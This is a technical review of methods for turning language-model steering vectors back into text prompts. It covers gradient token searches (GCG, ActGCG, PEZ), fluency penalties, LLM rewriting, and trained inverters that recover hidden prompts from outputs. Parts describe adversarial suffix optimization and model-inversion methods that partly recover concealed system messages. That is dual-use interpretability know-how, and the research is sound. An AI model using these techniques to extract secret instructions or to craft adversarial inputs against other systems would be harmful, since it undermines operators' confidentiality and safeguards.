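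The strength of the steering vector that defines the target makes a large difference. Akar tried values from 0.4 to 5 on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-1.7B, and the suffixes worked best at 2. At strength 1, the rate was 53.3% on Gemma-2-2B and 80.0% on Qwen3-1.7B. GCG is partly random, so Akar repeated four of the strengths on Gemma-2-2B with five random seeds. The results varied between seeds, but 2 remained the best overall. Most of the other experiments use a single seed, so their smaller differences could be noise.

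Akar tested suffix lengths from 5 to 50 tokens on Gemma-2-2B, with five seeds per length. Success tended to rise with length, but beyond 20 tokens the gain was small and the searches took longer. Twenty tokens also gave consistent results across seeds.

Numerical precision might matter too, because Akar's default number format, bf16, keeps only two or three significant digits, and rounding could hide small differences in loss between candidates. At strength 1 on Gemma-2-2B, the success rate was 70.0% with full 32-bit precision and 53.3% with bf16. The difference is five prompts out of thirty, which Akar considers within the variation between seeds.

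### One suffix for every prompt

The experiment above produces thirty different strings for thirty prompts, even though the steering vector is the same for every prompt. Each string at best reproduces the vector's effect on one prompt. A text that inverts the vector itself should also work on prompts the search never used.

Akar therefore also searches for a universal suffix, a single string meant to work for many prompts. The search sums the loss and gradients over 20 training prompts, so it keeps a swap only if the swap helps across the whole set. Akar then tests each finished suffix on 30 new prompts, and on the 20 training prompts in other models of the same family.

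| Model used in the search | Training prompts | New prompts | Other models (training prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 90.0% | 73.3% | Gemma-1.1-2B 65.0%, Gemma-2-9B 5.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 95.0% | 80.0% | Qwen2.5-1.5B 95.0%, Qwen3-4B 60.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.0% | 96.7% | Llama-3.2-1B 95.0% |

The models' results differ on this harder test. The Llama suffix works as well on new prompts as on those used in the search. The Gemma suffix falls to 73.3%, well below the 90% that the vector reached on Gemma-2-2B, so a single string reproduces the vector less fully than the per-prompt results suggest.

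The German suffixes transferred well between only some pairs of models, although Akar's abstract describes them as transferring well. The Gemma suffix worked on one of the 20 prompts in Gemma-2-9B. The larger model would very likely have followed anything that worked like a request for German, so the failure suggests that the suffix depends on details of Gemma-2-2B. The Qwen suffix worked on 95% of prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model from an earlier generation. A steering vector can't be reused directly in a model of a different width, because the two models' activations have different lengths.

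### Text before the prompt

A suffix can only affect the tokens that come after it, so it cannot imitate steering as Mishra and colleagues define it, which applies along the whole user message. A prefix, placed before the message, can in principle affect every position in it.

Akar ran the search with a prefix on Gemma-2-2B, once with a target that covers only the template tokens and once with a target that also covers the user's message.

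| Positions in the target | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template tokens only | 16.7% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Message and template tokens | 23.3% | 33.3% | 30.0% |

Even the best prefix did worse than the suffix's 86.7%, and at strengths 2 and 3 the wider target cut the success rate by about half. One reason may be that each further steered position can add a constraint that a match has to satisfy, as Zhu and Zhu's analysis of attention shows. In their measurements of real attention heads, errors generally grew with the number of steered or added tokens. Counting every token of the message equally also gives less weight in the loss to the template tokens, which are nearest to the reply.

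A simpler possible explanation for the low numbers is that the target was poor, rather than the search. Akar checked that the vector produces German when added at the template tokens, but didn't check whether it still does when also added along the message. If steering at all those positions at strength 2 damages the output, a prefix that matched the steered activations exactly would damage it too.

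### Turning the suffixes back into a vector

If a suffix has the same effect as the vector, it should be possible to recover a working vector from the suffix. Akar tests this on Gemma-2-2B by measuring, for each of the 30 prompts, the difference that the prompt's suffix makes to the activations at the template tokens in the four layers. Akar then removes the suffix and adds a steering vector, which is either that prompt's own difference or the mean difference over all 30 prompts.

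The mean vector produced German on 66.7% of prompts at strength 1 and 80.0% at strength 2, compared with 50.0% and 63.3% for the vectors from individual suffixes. Averaging probably helps here, as it does when building a vector from contrast prompts, because the quirks of individual random-looking strings tend to cancel out across thirty of them.

Adding back a suffix's own shift at strength 1 produced a German reply for only 50.0% of the prompts, compared with 26 of 30 when the suffixes were in the input, even though it should roughly restore the activations the suffix caused at the template tokens. When a suffix is in the input, every token of the reply can attend to it as well as to the template tokens, and the recovered vector doesn't reproduce that direct attention to the suffix. The four additions may also interfere with each other, because the shift added at layer 10 already produces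 part of the shift that the test adds again at layer 14.

The test shows that the recovered vector has the right effect, but not that it is the original vector, since quite different vectors can lead to nearly the same activations. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore conclude that to learn what a prompt does at one layer, one should replace its effect at that layer alone and leave the prompt in place for the others. Akar replaces the effect at four layers at once and reports only how often the model answers in German, not the cosine between the recovered and original vectors.

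### Soft suffixes as an upper bound

Akar estimates how much the restriction to real tokens worsens the match. For comparison, Akar trains a soft suffix, in which 20 free vectors replace the 20 token embeddings, by gradient descent for 150 steps on the same loss. Any string of real tokens is also a possible soft suffix, so the best soft suffix must match the target at least as well as the best string. In practice the soft suffixes reached lower losses than any string the search found.

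The table puts Akar's soft suffixes beside the searched strings, with German rates on the same 30 prompts.

| Model | Strength | Searched string | Soft suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 | 53.3% | 96.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 | 96.7% | 70.0% |

At strength 1, the soft suffixes do much better, so the steered activations are a good enough target and the search over real tokens is the limiting factor. At strength 2, the soft suffix on Qwen3-1.7B does much worse than the string, although its loss is lower. Many of its replies were empty, and Akar suspects that the vector is too strong at this setting and pushes the activations to values the model cannot turn into text. The soft suffix therefore gives an upper bound on how well text can match the target, but not on how often text can produce the behavior.

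The geometry of squared distance may explain why strings need a stronger target than soft suffixes. Suppose the best shift a string can cause has a cosine of $c$ with a scaled vector of length $R$. As in the earlier example, the closest shift has length $cR$, and its component along the vector has length $c \cdot cR = c^2R$. At a cosine of 0.6, the closest match supplies only 36% of the vector's push. Doubling the target's strength raises that to 72% of the original push. A soft suffix with a cosine near 1 already supplies nearly all of the push, so doubling its target overshoots. The pattern in the table fits this explanation, but it is untested because Akar tracked the cosine between whole activations, not between shifts.

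In a preliminary experiment, Mishra and colleagues also trained soft vectors with prefix tuning, which places the vectors in front of the prompt. They tried between 1 and 15 vectors and chose the best number for the particular prompt, but the model still didn't reproduce the steered reply. They point out that their theorem about exact matches doesn't extend to soft vectors, so it doesn't explain the failure.

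The two results are compatible because the experiments used different targets and different criteria for success. Mishra and colleagues took their target from a model steered at every position, including each token of the reply, while Akar's target covers only the template tokens. The criteria differ even more. Mishra and colleagues counted a soft prefix as successful only if it made the model produce the steered reply, whereas Akar counted any German reply that wasn't repetitive, whatever its content. The vectors differed too, and Akar's results with real tokens suggest that a prefix is harder to optimize than a suffix. These experiments don't show what would happen if Akar's German vector were added at every position and a soft prefix were judged by how probable it makes the steered replies.

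### PEZ, which keeps a soft copy of the string

A trained soft prompt stops working when it is converted to text. When Akar replaced each trained vector with the nearest real token, none of the replies were in German. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduces PEZ, a method that avoids this by using the nearest real tokens at every step of training.

PEZ maintains a soft prompt $P$. At each step, it finds the real token nearest to each vector, which gives a string with embeddings $P' = \mathrm{Proj}(P)$. It computes the gradient of the loss for this string, and then uses that gradient to update the soft prompt:

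$$P \leftarrow P - \gamma\,\nabla_{P'}\mathcal{L}(P'),$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size. When training ends, PEZ returns the string nearest to $P$.

The soft copy lets small steps add up. For example, a vocabulary might have two tokens with one-dimensional embeddings at 0 and 1, where the token at 1 gives the lower loss. The prompt starts at 0, and each update moves it 0.2 toward 1. A method that rounds to the nearest token after every update returns to 0 each time. PEZ keeps the unrounded value, so after three updates it reaches 0.6, where the nearest token is the better one. Wen and colleagues borrowed the idea from training neural networks whose weights can take only a few values, where keeping a continuous copy of each weight improves accuracy.

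PEZ also takes less compute per step than GCG, since it needs only one gradient computation and no batch of candidates. But it never checks whether a swap lowers the loss. Wen and colleagues used it on a small language model, GPT-2 Large, to learn ten-token prompts for judging whether movie reviews are positive. The model scored 80.8% with only a fixed template and 88.1% with a PEZ prompt, about as good as the two other token-based methods they tried. A soft prompt scored 93.4%, so restricting the prompt to real tokens lowers the score in this task as well.

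Akar's thesis describes PEZ but compares ActGCG only with ordinary GCG, the cosine loss and soft suffixes. We don't yet know whether PEZ would find better strings for steered activations. Testing this would take little work, because PEZ would need only a different loss.

### When a lower loss doesn't help

In the movie-review task, the loss measures performance on the task itself, and the soft prompt has both lower loss and higher accuracy. Wen and colleagues also looked for prompts that would make an image generator, Stable Diffusion, reproduce a given picture. In this task, the loss is only a proxy for the goal. Running the generator at every step would take too much compute, so they used CLIP, a model that places texts and images in one shared space, and searched for text close to the picture there.

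Wen and colleagues scored each generated image by its similarity to the original, using a larger CLIP model that played no part in the search. On images from the LAION dataset, PEZ prompts of eight tokens scored 0.697 and soft prompts of the same length scored 0.408. The soft prompts also did worse on the three other datasets. Longer prompts had the same problem, since they always fit the CLIP target better but the generated images were best at about 16 tokens.

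Williams and colleagues compared GCG, PEZ and other searches on the same kind of task and reached a similar conclusion. The searches minimized their loss effectively, but text from an off-the-shelf captioning model, which did no searching, often produced images closer to those from the original prompt.

Distance to steered activations is also a proxy, because the goal is for the model to behave as it does under the vector. The proxy works well for German, except when a soft suffix reduces the distance too far. For refusal, the only other concept Akar tried, the loss fell about as much, but the suffixes produced the intended change in behavior much less reliably, partly because the refusal vector itself was weaker.

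The two concepts had different outcomes, and two cases are too few to show which is typical. German is probably one of the easier cases, because a few words are enough to ask for it and a short program can check the result. All the models in the search had at most four billion parameters, and most of the searches, including Akar's for a shared suffix, ran with one random seed.

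## Keeping the searched text readable

Akar's search chose tokens only by how much they lowered the activation loss, so nothing kept its strings readable. The simplest fix is to add a loss term that rewards fluent text. Other methods use a language model to rewrite the string partway through the search or to write every candidate.

### A penalty for improbable text

A language model assigns higher probabilities to the tokens of fluent text than to those of gibberish. For a string $s$ of $n$ tokens, the average cross-entropy is

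$$C(s) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(s_i \mid s_{<i}).$$

A token with probability 0.1 adds about 2.3 to the sum, and one with probability 0.0001 adds about 9.2. Some papers report the perplexity, $e^{C(s)}$, instead. A search with a fluency penalty minimizes $\mathcal{L}(s) + \lambda C(s)$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the original loss and the weight $\lambda$ controls the tradeoff between the match and fluency.

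The right weight on readability depends on the target and isn't known in advance, so *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) searches with several weights at once. Its method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), extends GCG and looks for text that strongly activates some part of a model, such as a direction in the residual stream or a neuron (a single unit in an MLP layer). At weight $\lambda$, a string $s$ scores $f(s) - \lambda C(s)$, where $f(s)$ is the activation it causes and $C(s)$ is the penalty for unreadable text. The paper runs the search on Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters.

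1. Keep eight strings of 12 tokens, one for each of eight weights between 0.1 and 10.
2. For each string, shortlist 512 tokens per position by gradient, as in GCG, and make 32 variants that each differ from it in one token.
3. Pool the 256 variants. For each weight, keep the variant with the best score at that weight. One variant may fill several places.
4. Every 30 steps, pick a weight at random, keep only the best string for it, and continue from there. This helps the search escape dead ends.

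After 300 steps, the search returns a Pareto frontier, the set of strings for which it found no alternative that is both more fluent and more strongly activating. A person can then choose how much fluency to give up for stronger activation. The strings below all activate the same neuron in layer 10, which responds to phrases that introduce examples.

| Average cross-entropy | Activation | String |
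|---|---|---|
| 3.48 | 7.34 | Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example |
| 3.81 | 6.71 | priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if |
| 6.85 | 8.06 | Select Correspond with Source (For exampl, |
| 7.68 | 10.13 | Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example |

The first string scores higher than the last if the weight $\lambda$ is above about 0.66, and lower if it is below. A small change in the weight can therefore switch the choice from near-English to gibberish.

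The table also shows that cross-entropy is only a rough measure of readability. Nobody would write the second string, yet it is about as probable as ordinary text of the same length, which has an average cross-entropy of 3.7 on the Pile, a large collection of documents. All four strings are still descriptive in the sense used earlier, because a reader can guess from them what the neuron responds to.

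Requiring fluency also makes the search harder. If an important word consists of two tokens, replacing either one alone produces a broken word, which increases the penalty, and the activation may not rise until both are in place. A method that swaps one token at a time can therefore get stuck. Across 60 runs on the neuron in the table, each from a different random start, the best activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among strings with a cross-entropy below 5, it ranged from 0 to 8.6. One unsuccessful run is therefore weak evidence that no fluent string would work.

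EPO's score differs from the loss that a steering inverse needs because it rewards a large activation along a direction and ignores everything else the text does. In the earlier example, a shift of length 24 with a cosine of 0.6 lies further from the scaled steering vector than no shift. EPO would score it higher than a perfect match, because its component along the vector is 14.4 and the vector's length is 10. The negative of the activation-matching loss could replace $f(s)$, but Akar does not try a fluency penalty. The penalty's weights would also need rescaling, since Thompson and colleagues chose theirs for targets of about the same size as the cross-entropy.

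### How much a fluent string can encode

Requiring fluency rules out most strings, as a counting argument shows. The argument is not from a published source. Without this requirement, each token chosen from a vocabulary of $2^{16}$ can carry 16 bits, so a string of 20 tokens can carry 320 bits.

If a string of $n$ tokens has an average cross-entropy of at most $b$ bits per token, its probability is at least $2^{-bn}$. The probabilities of all strings of $n$ tokens add up to 1, so there are at most $2^{bn}$ such strings. A fluent string therefore carries at most $b$ bits per token.

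Thompson and colleagues report an average of 3.7 nats, or about 5.3 bits, for 12-token pieces of the Pile, which gives a value for $b$. They treat strings below 6 nats, or 8.7 bits, as within the range of ordinary text. They also note that perplexity on such short texts is higher than a language model's typical loss, so longer passages should have lower values. The last two rows of the table assume 3 and 4 bits for these longer passages.

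| Text allowed | Bits per token | Tokens needed to carry 320 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Any string of tokens | 16 | 20 |
| Up to the 6-nat cutoff | 8.7 | 37 |
| Up to the average for short texts | 5.3 | 60 |
| Longer fluent text (assumed) | 4 | 80 |
| Longer fluent text (assumed) | 3 | 107 |

A fluent string therefore has to be roughly two to five times as long as a free one to give the search as many choices. Replacing 16 bits per token with $b$ in the earlier bound on distance gives $\varepsilon \ge R\cdot 2^{-bn/d}$. If steering targets varied over only 96 dimensions, as in the earlier hypothetical case, the lower bound for free 20-token strings would be $0.10R$. For fluent strings of the same length, at 5.3 bits per token, it would be $0.46R$, and they would need 60 tokens to bring it back down to $0.10R$.

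These limits matter most for arbitrary targets. A request for German takes only a few words because English already has a phrase for that behavior, and its length doesn't depend on how many other texts are possible. Extra length also brings in more content, which adds to the distance.

Thompson and colleagues drew 50 random directions at each of seven layers of Pythia-12B and searched for text whose normalized activations aligned with each one as strongly as possible. Without a fluency limit, EPO reached higher alignments than the best match in 100 million tokens of the Pile. When they counted only strings below the 6-nat cutoff, EPO's alignments were broadly similar to those of the best Pile matches but slightly lower, so its advantage came from strings above the cutoff. EPO was still far more efficient, since it tested only about 77,000 strings for each direction.

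Alignment was also substantially lower in the middle layers, where people usually steer. However, fluent text may reach difference-of-means vectors more easily, since they are not random directions.

### Fluency weights and human ratings

*ADAPT* takes a different approach to fluency by starting from text to which a language model assigns high probability, then refining it. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) designed the method to find text that strongly activates one latent of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary, and each entry in the dictionary is a latent.

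ADAPT's search begins with single tokens. It extends them with tokens the model predicts as likely, sometimes inserting one in the middle, and keeps the strings with the highest activation. It then refines these by swapping tokens, drawing replacements equally often from GCG's gradient shortlist and from the model's own predictions. The fluency penalty starts near zero and rises during the search. ADAPT also refines several groups of strings separately, so that variants of one early success don't crowd out the rest.

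Across 486 latents of Gemma-2-2B, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% and than EPO on 78.6%. GCG beat EPO on 63.2%. Cardoso and colleagues attribute part of EPO's weakness to its strings tending to become small variations of one another at different levels of fluency, while their version of GCG runs six independent searches and keeps the best result.

Part of ADAPT's advantage comes from tokens that gradients miss. Cardoso and colleagues took partly optimized strings, generated swaps from the model's predictions, and checked how the gradient would have ranked the swaps that raised the activation. Many of these swaps had poor gradient ranks, and the worst-ranked ones were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. Fluent text needs such tokens, so this bias may be one reason gradient searches produce gibberish.

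A fluency penalty might still help a search by steering it away from isolated strings of gibberish that score well but lead to nothing better. Cardoso and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty to GCG with weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9, on 50 latents chosen to be hard for GCG. Higher weights lowered the activations across the whole set, so the penalty hindered the search. Cardoso and colleagues kept the weight constant from the first step, and they point out that the result is not direct evidence about ADAPT's penalty, which starts late in the search.

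Three raters, one of them an author, also judged whether the strings made sense. They scored strings for 60 latents from GCG, GCG with a penalty weight of 1, and ADAPT. A score of 1 meant the rater saw no pattern, 3 meant the pattern was understandable but not from the string alone, and 5 meant it was obvious and matched the known examples. Agreement between raters was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

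The fluency penalty made no significant difference to GCG's ratings. Higher activation went with better ratings for GCG (a correlation of 0.645), even without any pressure toward fluency. ADAPT's strings got significantly higher ratings than the others, but ADAPT also reaches higher activations. Cardoso and colleagues did not have raters score ADAPT without the penalty, so the ratings don't show whether fluency contributed.

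A string can get a high rating without reading well. One ADAPT string had to activate both a latent for Marvel films and one for magnets. The string was "times aanki Stark magnet first unveiled as the". Someone who knows the topics can spot both, since Tony Stark is a Marvel character, but the string is not English. The raters also saw an explanation of each latent before scoring its strings, so their scores measure whether a string fits a known pattern, which is easier than working out an unknown one. Someone reading a recovered prompt to learn what a steering vector does has no such explanation.

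The results are similar when the target is a prompt's output instead of an activation. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) used GCG to find strings that make a model produce nearly the same distribution of replies as an ordinary prompt does. Adding a fluency penalty made the strings more fluent but moved the replies further from the original's. The penalized string matched more closely than the unpenalized one on only 30 of 100 prompts. Limiting the search to tokens found in English text removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens and made no significant difference to the match.

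The capacity calculation suggests why the two restrictions had different effects. Removing about half of the vocabulary reduces capacity by less than one bit per token. This small reduction barely limits the search, but it also barely improves readability, because a random sequence of English word pieces is still gibberish. The fluency penalty restricts how tokens combine, which removes far more strings.

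### A language model rewrites the string

A search can let tokens vary freely and have a language model repair the result, instead of pushing every swap toward fluency. Cardoso and colleagues describe two extensions of EPO that do this, both from the ContextBench benchmark. EPO-Assist periodically asks a large language model for new variations on the current strings and adds them to the pool. EPO-Inpainting freezes the tokens with the highest activation and regenerates the rest with a second model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text.

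Akar applies the idea to steered activations in the search for a single suffix that works on many prompts. After 125 of the 250 steps, Akar asks a larger language model to rewrite the current suffix as coherent text of the same length, and the search continues from the result. In a second version, the rewrite comes only after the last step. The table gives the share of 30 new prompts that the model answered in German.

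| Model searched | Rewriter | No rewrite | Rewrite halfway | Rewrite at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GPT-5.5 | 73.3% | 96.7% | 70.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | 73.3% | 83.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5.5 | 96.7% | 100.0% | 93.3% |

The halfway rewrite with GPT-5.5 raised the count on Gemma-2-2B from 22 prompts to 29. The gain on Llama-3.1-8B was only three prompts, which could be noise, since each result comes from one random seed and one call to the rewriter. For refusal, a halfway rewrite generally did worse than no rewrite.

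The improvement in German did not come with a closer match to the steered activations. The rewrite changed the loss sharply, but by the end of the search the loss was not clearly different from that of a run without a rewrite. Akar suggests that the rewrite gives the search a fresh start, which helps it explore new strings more effectively.

Another explanation is that the rewriter supplied the word "German" itself, or some other plain request for the language. The results on other models favor this, because an ordinary request would be expected to work on them too. The unrewritten suffix from Gemma-2-2B almost never worked on the larger Gemma-2-9B, but after a halfway rewrite by either model, it worked on all 30 new prompts there. With Llama-3.1-8B as the rewriter, the suffix did better on Gemma-2-9B, which played no part in the search, than on Gemma-2-2B (100% against 83.3%).

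Even if the rewriter did write "German", what that means depends on how it got there. If the half-finished suffix contained enough hints to identify the language, then the search and the rewriter together decoded the vector into words, which is the purpose of a readable inverse. If the rewriter got the goal some other way, we learn nothing about the vector from its success. Akar says only that the rewriter was asked for a coherent version of the same length, and the thesis shows no suffix from before or after the rewrite.

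Two further runs would help distinguish between the explanations. One would restart the search at step 125 from random tokens to test the value of a fresh start. The other would prevent the rewriter from using any word for the German language.

The halfway rewrite also doesn't guarantee a readable result, because the search that follows has another 125 chances to swap a token and no penalty for making the text less readable. Akar does not measure how readable the final suffixes are. Only the rewrite at the end leaves the rewriter's text unchanged, so it gives the safest estimate of how well readable text worked in these experiments.

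The results of that version vary widely. On Llama-3.2-3B, the text GPT-5.5 wrote at the end worked on 28 of 30 prompts, one fewer than the raw suffix. On Gemma-2-2B, GPT-5.5's text worked on 21 prompts and the raw suffix on 22, but Llama-3.1-8B's text never worked. So a readable text can roughly match an unreadable one in judged behavior, but this depends on which model does the rewriting.

### Starting from a plain request

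Another option is to start from readable text and hope that the search improves it without making it unreadable. Akar repeated the per-prompt searches with "Please answer in German" as the starting suffix instead of the row of x's.

| Model | Starting from x's | Starting from the request |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 96.7% | 90.0% |
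| Qwen3-4B | 96.7% | 93.3% |

The starting point had essentially no effect on the success rate, which differed by at most two prompts out of 30. Akar concludes that the search does not preserve coherence between tokens. That is plausible because the loss doesn't reward coherence, but the success rates alone can't establish it, since they would be the same if some searches had barely changed the request.

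The thesis doesn't report how often "Please answer in German" works by itself, or how far its activations are from the steered ones. Without that success rate, we can't tell whether the search helped. The search's 86.7% success rate in Gemma-2-2B is an improvement if the plain request produces German on only 20 of the 30 prompts, but if the request works on all 30, then 250 steps of optimization made a readable suffix worse.

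The activation distance would help show whether readable text can match a steering vector internally. If the request's activations are about as close to the steered ones as those of the searched strings, then a readable inverse exists by that standard, and the gibberish adds nothing. If they are much farther away but the request produces German more often, then matching the steered activations is the wrong goal for anyone who wants readable text, because the loss would lead the search away from a better prompt.

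Measuring this would take very little computation compared with one search. Adding several paraphrases would also supply the reference point for distance described earlier.

### A language model writes every candidate

Instead of swapping tokens, a search can use a language model to propose a batch of ordinary sentences. The target model runs on each one, and a score measures how close the resulting activations are to the steered ones. The language model is then given the best candidates with their scores and proposes new ones. This method needs no gradients, and every candidate is readable. However, it tests far fewer strings than GCG, and it can find only the kinds of text that the proposing model generates.

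In a preliminary trial of a related method, Mishra and colleagues used GEPA to search for prompts that reproduce a steered model's replies. In GEPA, a language model revises a prompt over successive rounds to improve a score. The prompts it found typically asked the model to repeat the steered reply and included part of it. Even so, the model did not produce the reply naturally, and its activations did not align with the steered ones.

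This happens because a prompt scored on reproducing one particular reply can do well just by quoting it. Such a prompt reveals nothing about the behavior in general. Scoring each prompt on questions that the search never used would remove this advantage, because quoting the answer to one question doesn't help with another.

An activation score would probably not reward quoting the steered reply, since even a verbatim copy left the activations far from the steered ones in the copying trial described earlier. However, squared distance would still favor texts with little content of their own.

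The GEPA trial is weak evidence about proposals scored on activation distance, because it scored prompts on the model's replies and Mishra and colleagues give no distances. The examples they show also come from a vector that reduces refusals, and a model may decline a plain request to refuse less when it wouldn't decline a request for German. The smallest useful version of the search would score a few dozen ordinary requests for German, such as "Please answer in German", on the activation loss.

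## Decoders trained to recover text from vectors

A token search starts from scratch for each steering vector and tests tens of thousands of strings or more. A trained decoder uses computation up front to learn from many pairs of vectors and texts, but then it needs only a few runs to produce a text for a new vector. The decoder is usually a language model, so its output is fluent without a penalty for gibberish.

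Researchers have trained decoders to recover text from text embeddings, output probabilities and soft prompts. No published work seems to have trained one to turn steering vectors into prompts, so the evidence is indirect. Soft prompts are the closest case that anyone has measured.

### Text embeddings

An encoder model turns a passage into a single vector, called a text embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) introduces vec2text, a method for reconstructing a passage from its embedding alone. A trained inverter converts the embedding into a sequence of vectors that T5-base, a small pretrained language model, processes as if they were tokens, generating a first guess. A second trained model, the corrector, then revises the guess over several rounds.

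Let $f$ be the encoder and $e^*$ the target embedding. *The Semantic Bottleneck* (2026), which uses this method to decode speech from brain recordings, writes the two parts as

$$x_0 \sim p_\theta(x \mid e^*), \qquad x_{t+1} \sim p_\phi(x \mid x_t,\, f(x_t),\, e^*).$$

The corrector takes as input the text of the current guess, the guess's embedding and the target embedding. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), a reproduction study, reports that it also receives the difference between the two embeddings.

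Suppose the passage is "The train to Bremen leaves at nine" and the first guess is "The train to Berlin departs at nine". The guess's embedding differs from the target by a small vector, whose direction carries information about which words are wrong. The corrector trains on many such differences paired with the correct text, so it can propose a better sentence without computing gradients or testing swaps. One example in the 2023 paper takes four rounds to recover exactly. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) notes that vec2text, in its strongest setting, recovered 92% of 32-token passages word for word.

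This success depends on some text having produced the target embedding and on having the encoder available to check each guess. With steering, anyone who can add the vector can also run the model to check guesses, but no text produced the vector.

### Output probabilities

In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) try to recover a hidden prompt from the probabilities that a model assigns to the next token. Llama-2 7B produces 32,000 of these, one for each token in its vocabulary. They take the logarithms, cut the list into 42 pieces, and use a small network to turn each piece into a vector that T5-base takes as input. T5-base is trained to output the text of the prompt, up to 64 tokens long. The training data are 2.33 million instructions from public collections of user and system prompts, each paired with the distribution that Llama-2 produced after it.

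The decoder recovered 27% of held-out prompts exactly, and many of its other answers were close. It turned a question about the rules of a sit-and-go poker tournament into one about a Texas hold'em tournament, and a question about *Of Mice and Men* into one about *The Catcher in the Rye*. It preserves a prompt's form and topic better than its names. Losing the names matters less for an instruction such as "answer in German" than for a trivia question.

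The decoder may also use information that has little to do with behavior. Morris and colleagues replaced one word of a Wikipedia passage with a synonym and measured how much the next-token distribution changed. The KL divergence can fall to zero as the swap moves further back in the text, because it mostly reflects the likely tokens. But the probabilities still differed at 16-bit precision, and much of the difference was in tokens the model would almost never choose. Reconstruction stayed poor until the decoder received nearly the whole distribution. A steering vector also changes the probabilities of unlikely tokens, possibly in ways that no training prompt did, so a decoder that depends on them could go wrong even when the steered replies look ordinary.

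Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, improve on this by reading several generation steps instead of one. Their method, PILS, depends on a fact about the last layer. A model scores each token $i$ by multiplying its final activation $h$ with a fixed vector $w_i$, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Subtracting the log probability of a reference token $r$ removes the normalizing term, which leaves

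$$\log p_i - \log p_r = (w_i - w_r)\cdot h.$$

Each of these differences is a linear function of $h$. If $h$ has $D$ dimensions, $D$ independent differences determine it. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this would reduce the 100,277 log probabilities per step to about 4,600. So although PILS takes probabilities as input, it is in effect a decoder for final-layer activations.

The representation is compact enough for the decoder to read a whole sequence of steps, which helps because parts of a prompt often show up only later in the reply. In one example, the word "afraid" in the prompt became recoverable once the reply contained "fear". Nazir and colleagues trained on the same 2-million-instruction collection, again with T5-base as the decoder. The table gives the share of prompts to Llama 2 Chat that different inverters recovered exactly.

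| Test prompts | Reply text only | Probabilities, one step | PILS, 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held out from the training collection | 21.1% | 23.4% | 51.1% |
| Requests for code | 16.9% | 8.2% | 60.5% |
| Human-written chat requests | 1.2% | 6.6% | 13.0% |

Even the best method recovers few of the chat requests, which differ most from its training data. Hidden system messages, the instructions a developer places before a conversation, were harder still. On one collection of them, PILS had a token F1 of 38.3, compared with 88.9 on held-out user prompts. A score of 100 means that the recovered and true prompts contain the same tokens. Nazir and colleagues attribute the gap to training that discourages models from revealing system messages. The inverter had also been trained mostly on other kinds of prompt, and fine-tuning it on 50 examples raised its system-message score to 50.7.

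System messages are the more relevant comparison for steering because, like steering vectors, they change how a model answers a question the observer can already see. The low score suggests that a decoder for steering vectors would need training examples of that kind.

Detailed inputs may also make a decoder transfer less well to other models. When Nazir and colleagues trained PILS on Llama 2 and applied it to Mistral 7B Instruct, its token F1 was 37.7, while the method that reads only replies scored 61.0. They speculate that PILS learns features specific to the model it was trained on. Steering changes a model's activations but not its weights, and nobody has tested which kind of inverter works better under that change.

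### What would have to change for a steering vector

*Rep2Text* (2025) trains a decoder to reconstruct a whole input text from a language model's activation at the last token, which is nearly the same kind of input as a steering vector. But the decoder is trained to recover the text that produced the activation, which is also the target of SipIt and the other searches that recover prompts from activations. A difference-of-means vector is one average subtracted from another, and no input text produced it.

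The vec2text loop can do without a source text if something else replaces the encoder. The following design is a sketch, not a published method. For an instruction $s$, take $n$ ordinary questions and measure the average shift that $s$ induces at the steering layer and position:

$$g(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl[a(x_j \,\|\, s) - a(x_j)\bigr].$$

Here $a(x_j)$ is the activation for question $x_j$ alone, and $a(x_j \,\|\, s)$ is the activation with the instruction added. The decoder would generate an instruction $s$ from the scaled vector $\alpha v$, run the model to measure $g(s)$, and pass the difference $\alpha v - g(s)$ to a corrector. The test would be whether the unsteered model, given $s$, behaves like the steered one, since there is no original text to recover.

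The training texts would also have to change, because Vec2text returns passages and this decoder should return instructions. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives a suitable example from AxBench, a benchmark that compares steering methods with prompting. Under this instruction, the model must "include references to programming constructs and data structures" in its answers, even to a question about baking a cake. A training set could contain many such instructions, each paired with its measured shift.

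Building such a set would take fairly little compute. Measuring 100,000 instructions on 30 questions each takes 3 million runs of the model, while Akar's experiment with a separate search for each of 30 prompts tests 3.84 million candidate strings, each of which also needs a run.

*Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, Paper Notes' summary of a research paper, describes a decoder that recovers prompts from vectors representing writing style. The researchers write prompts that ask for particular styles, have a language model generate text from them, and train the decoder to recover each prompt from the style vector of the generated text. To check a recovered prompt, they generate new text with it and compare the new style vector with the original. However, unlike a steering vector, a style vector comes from one specific text.

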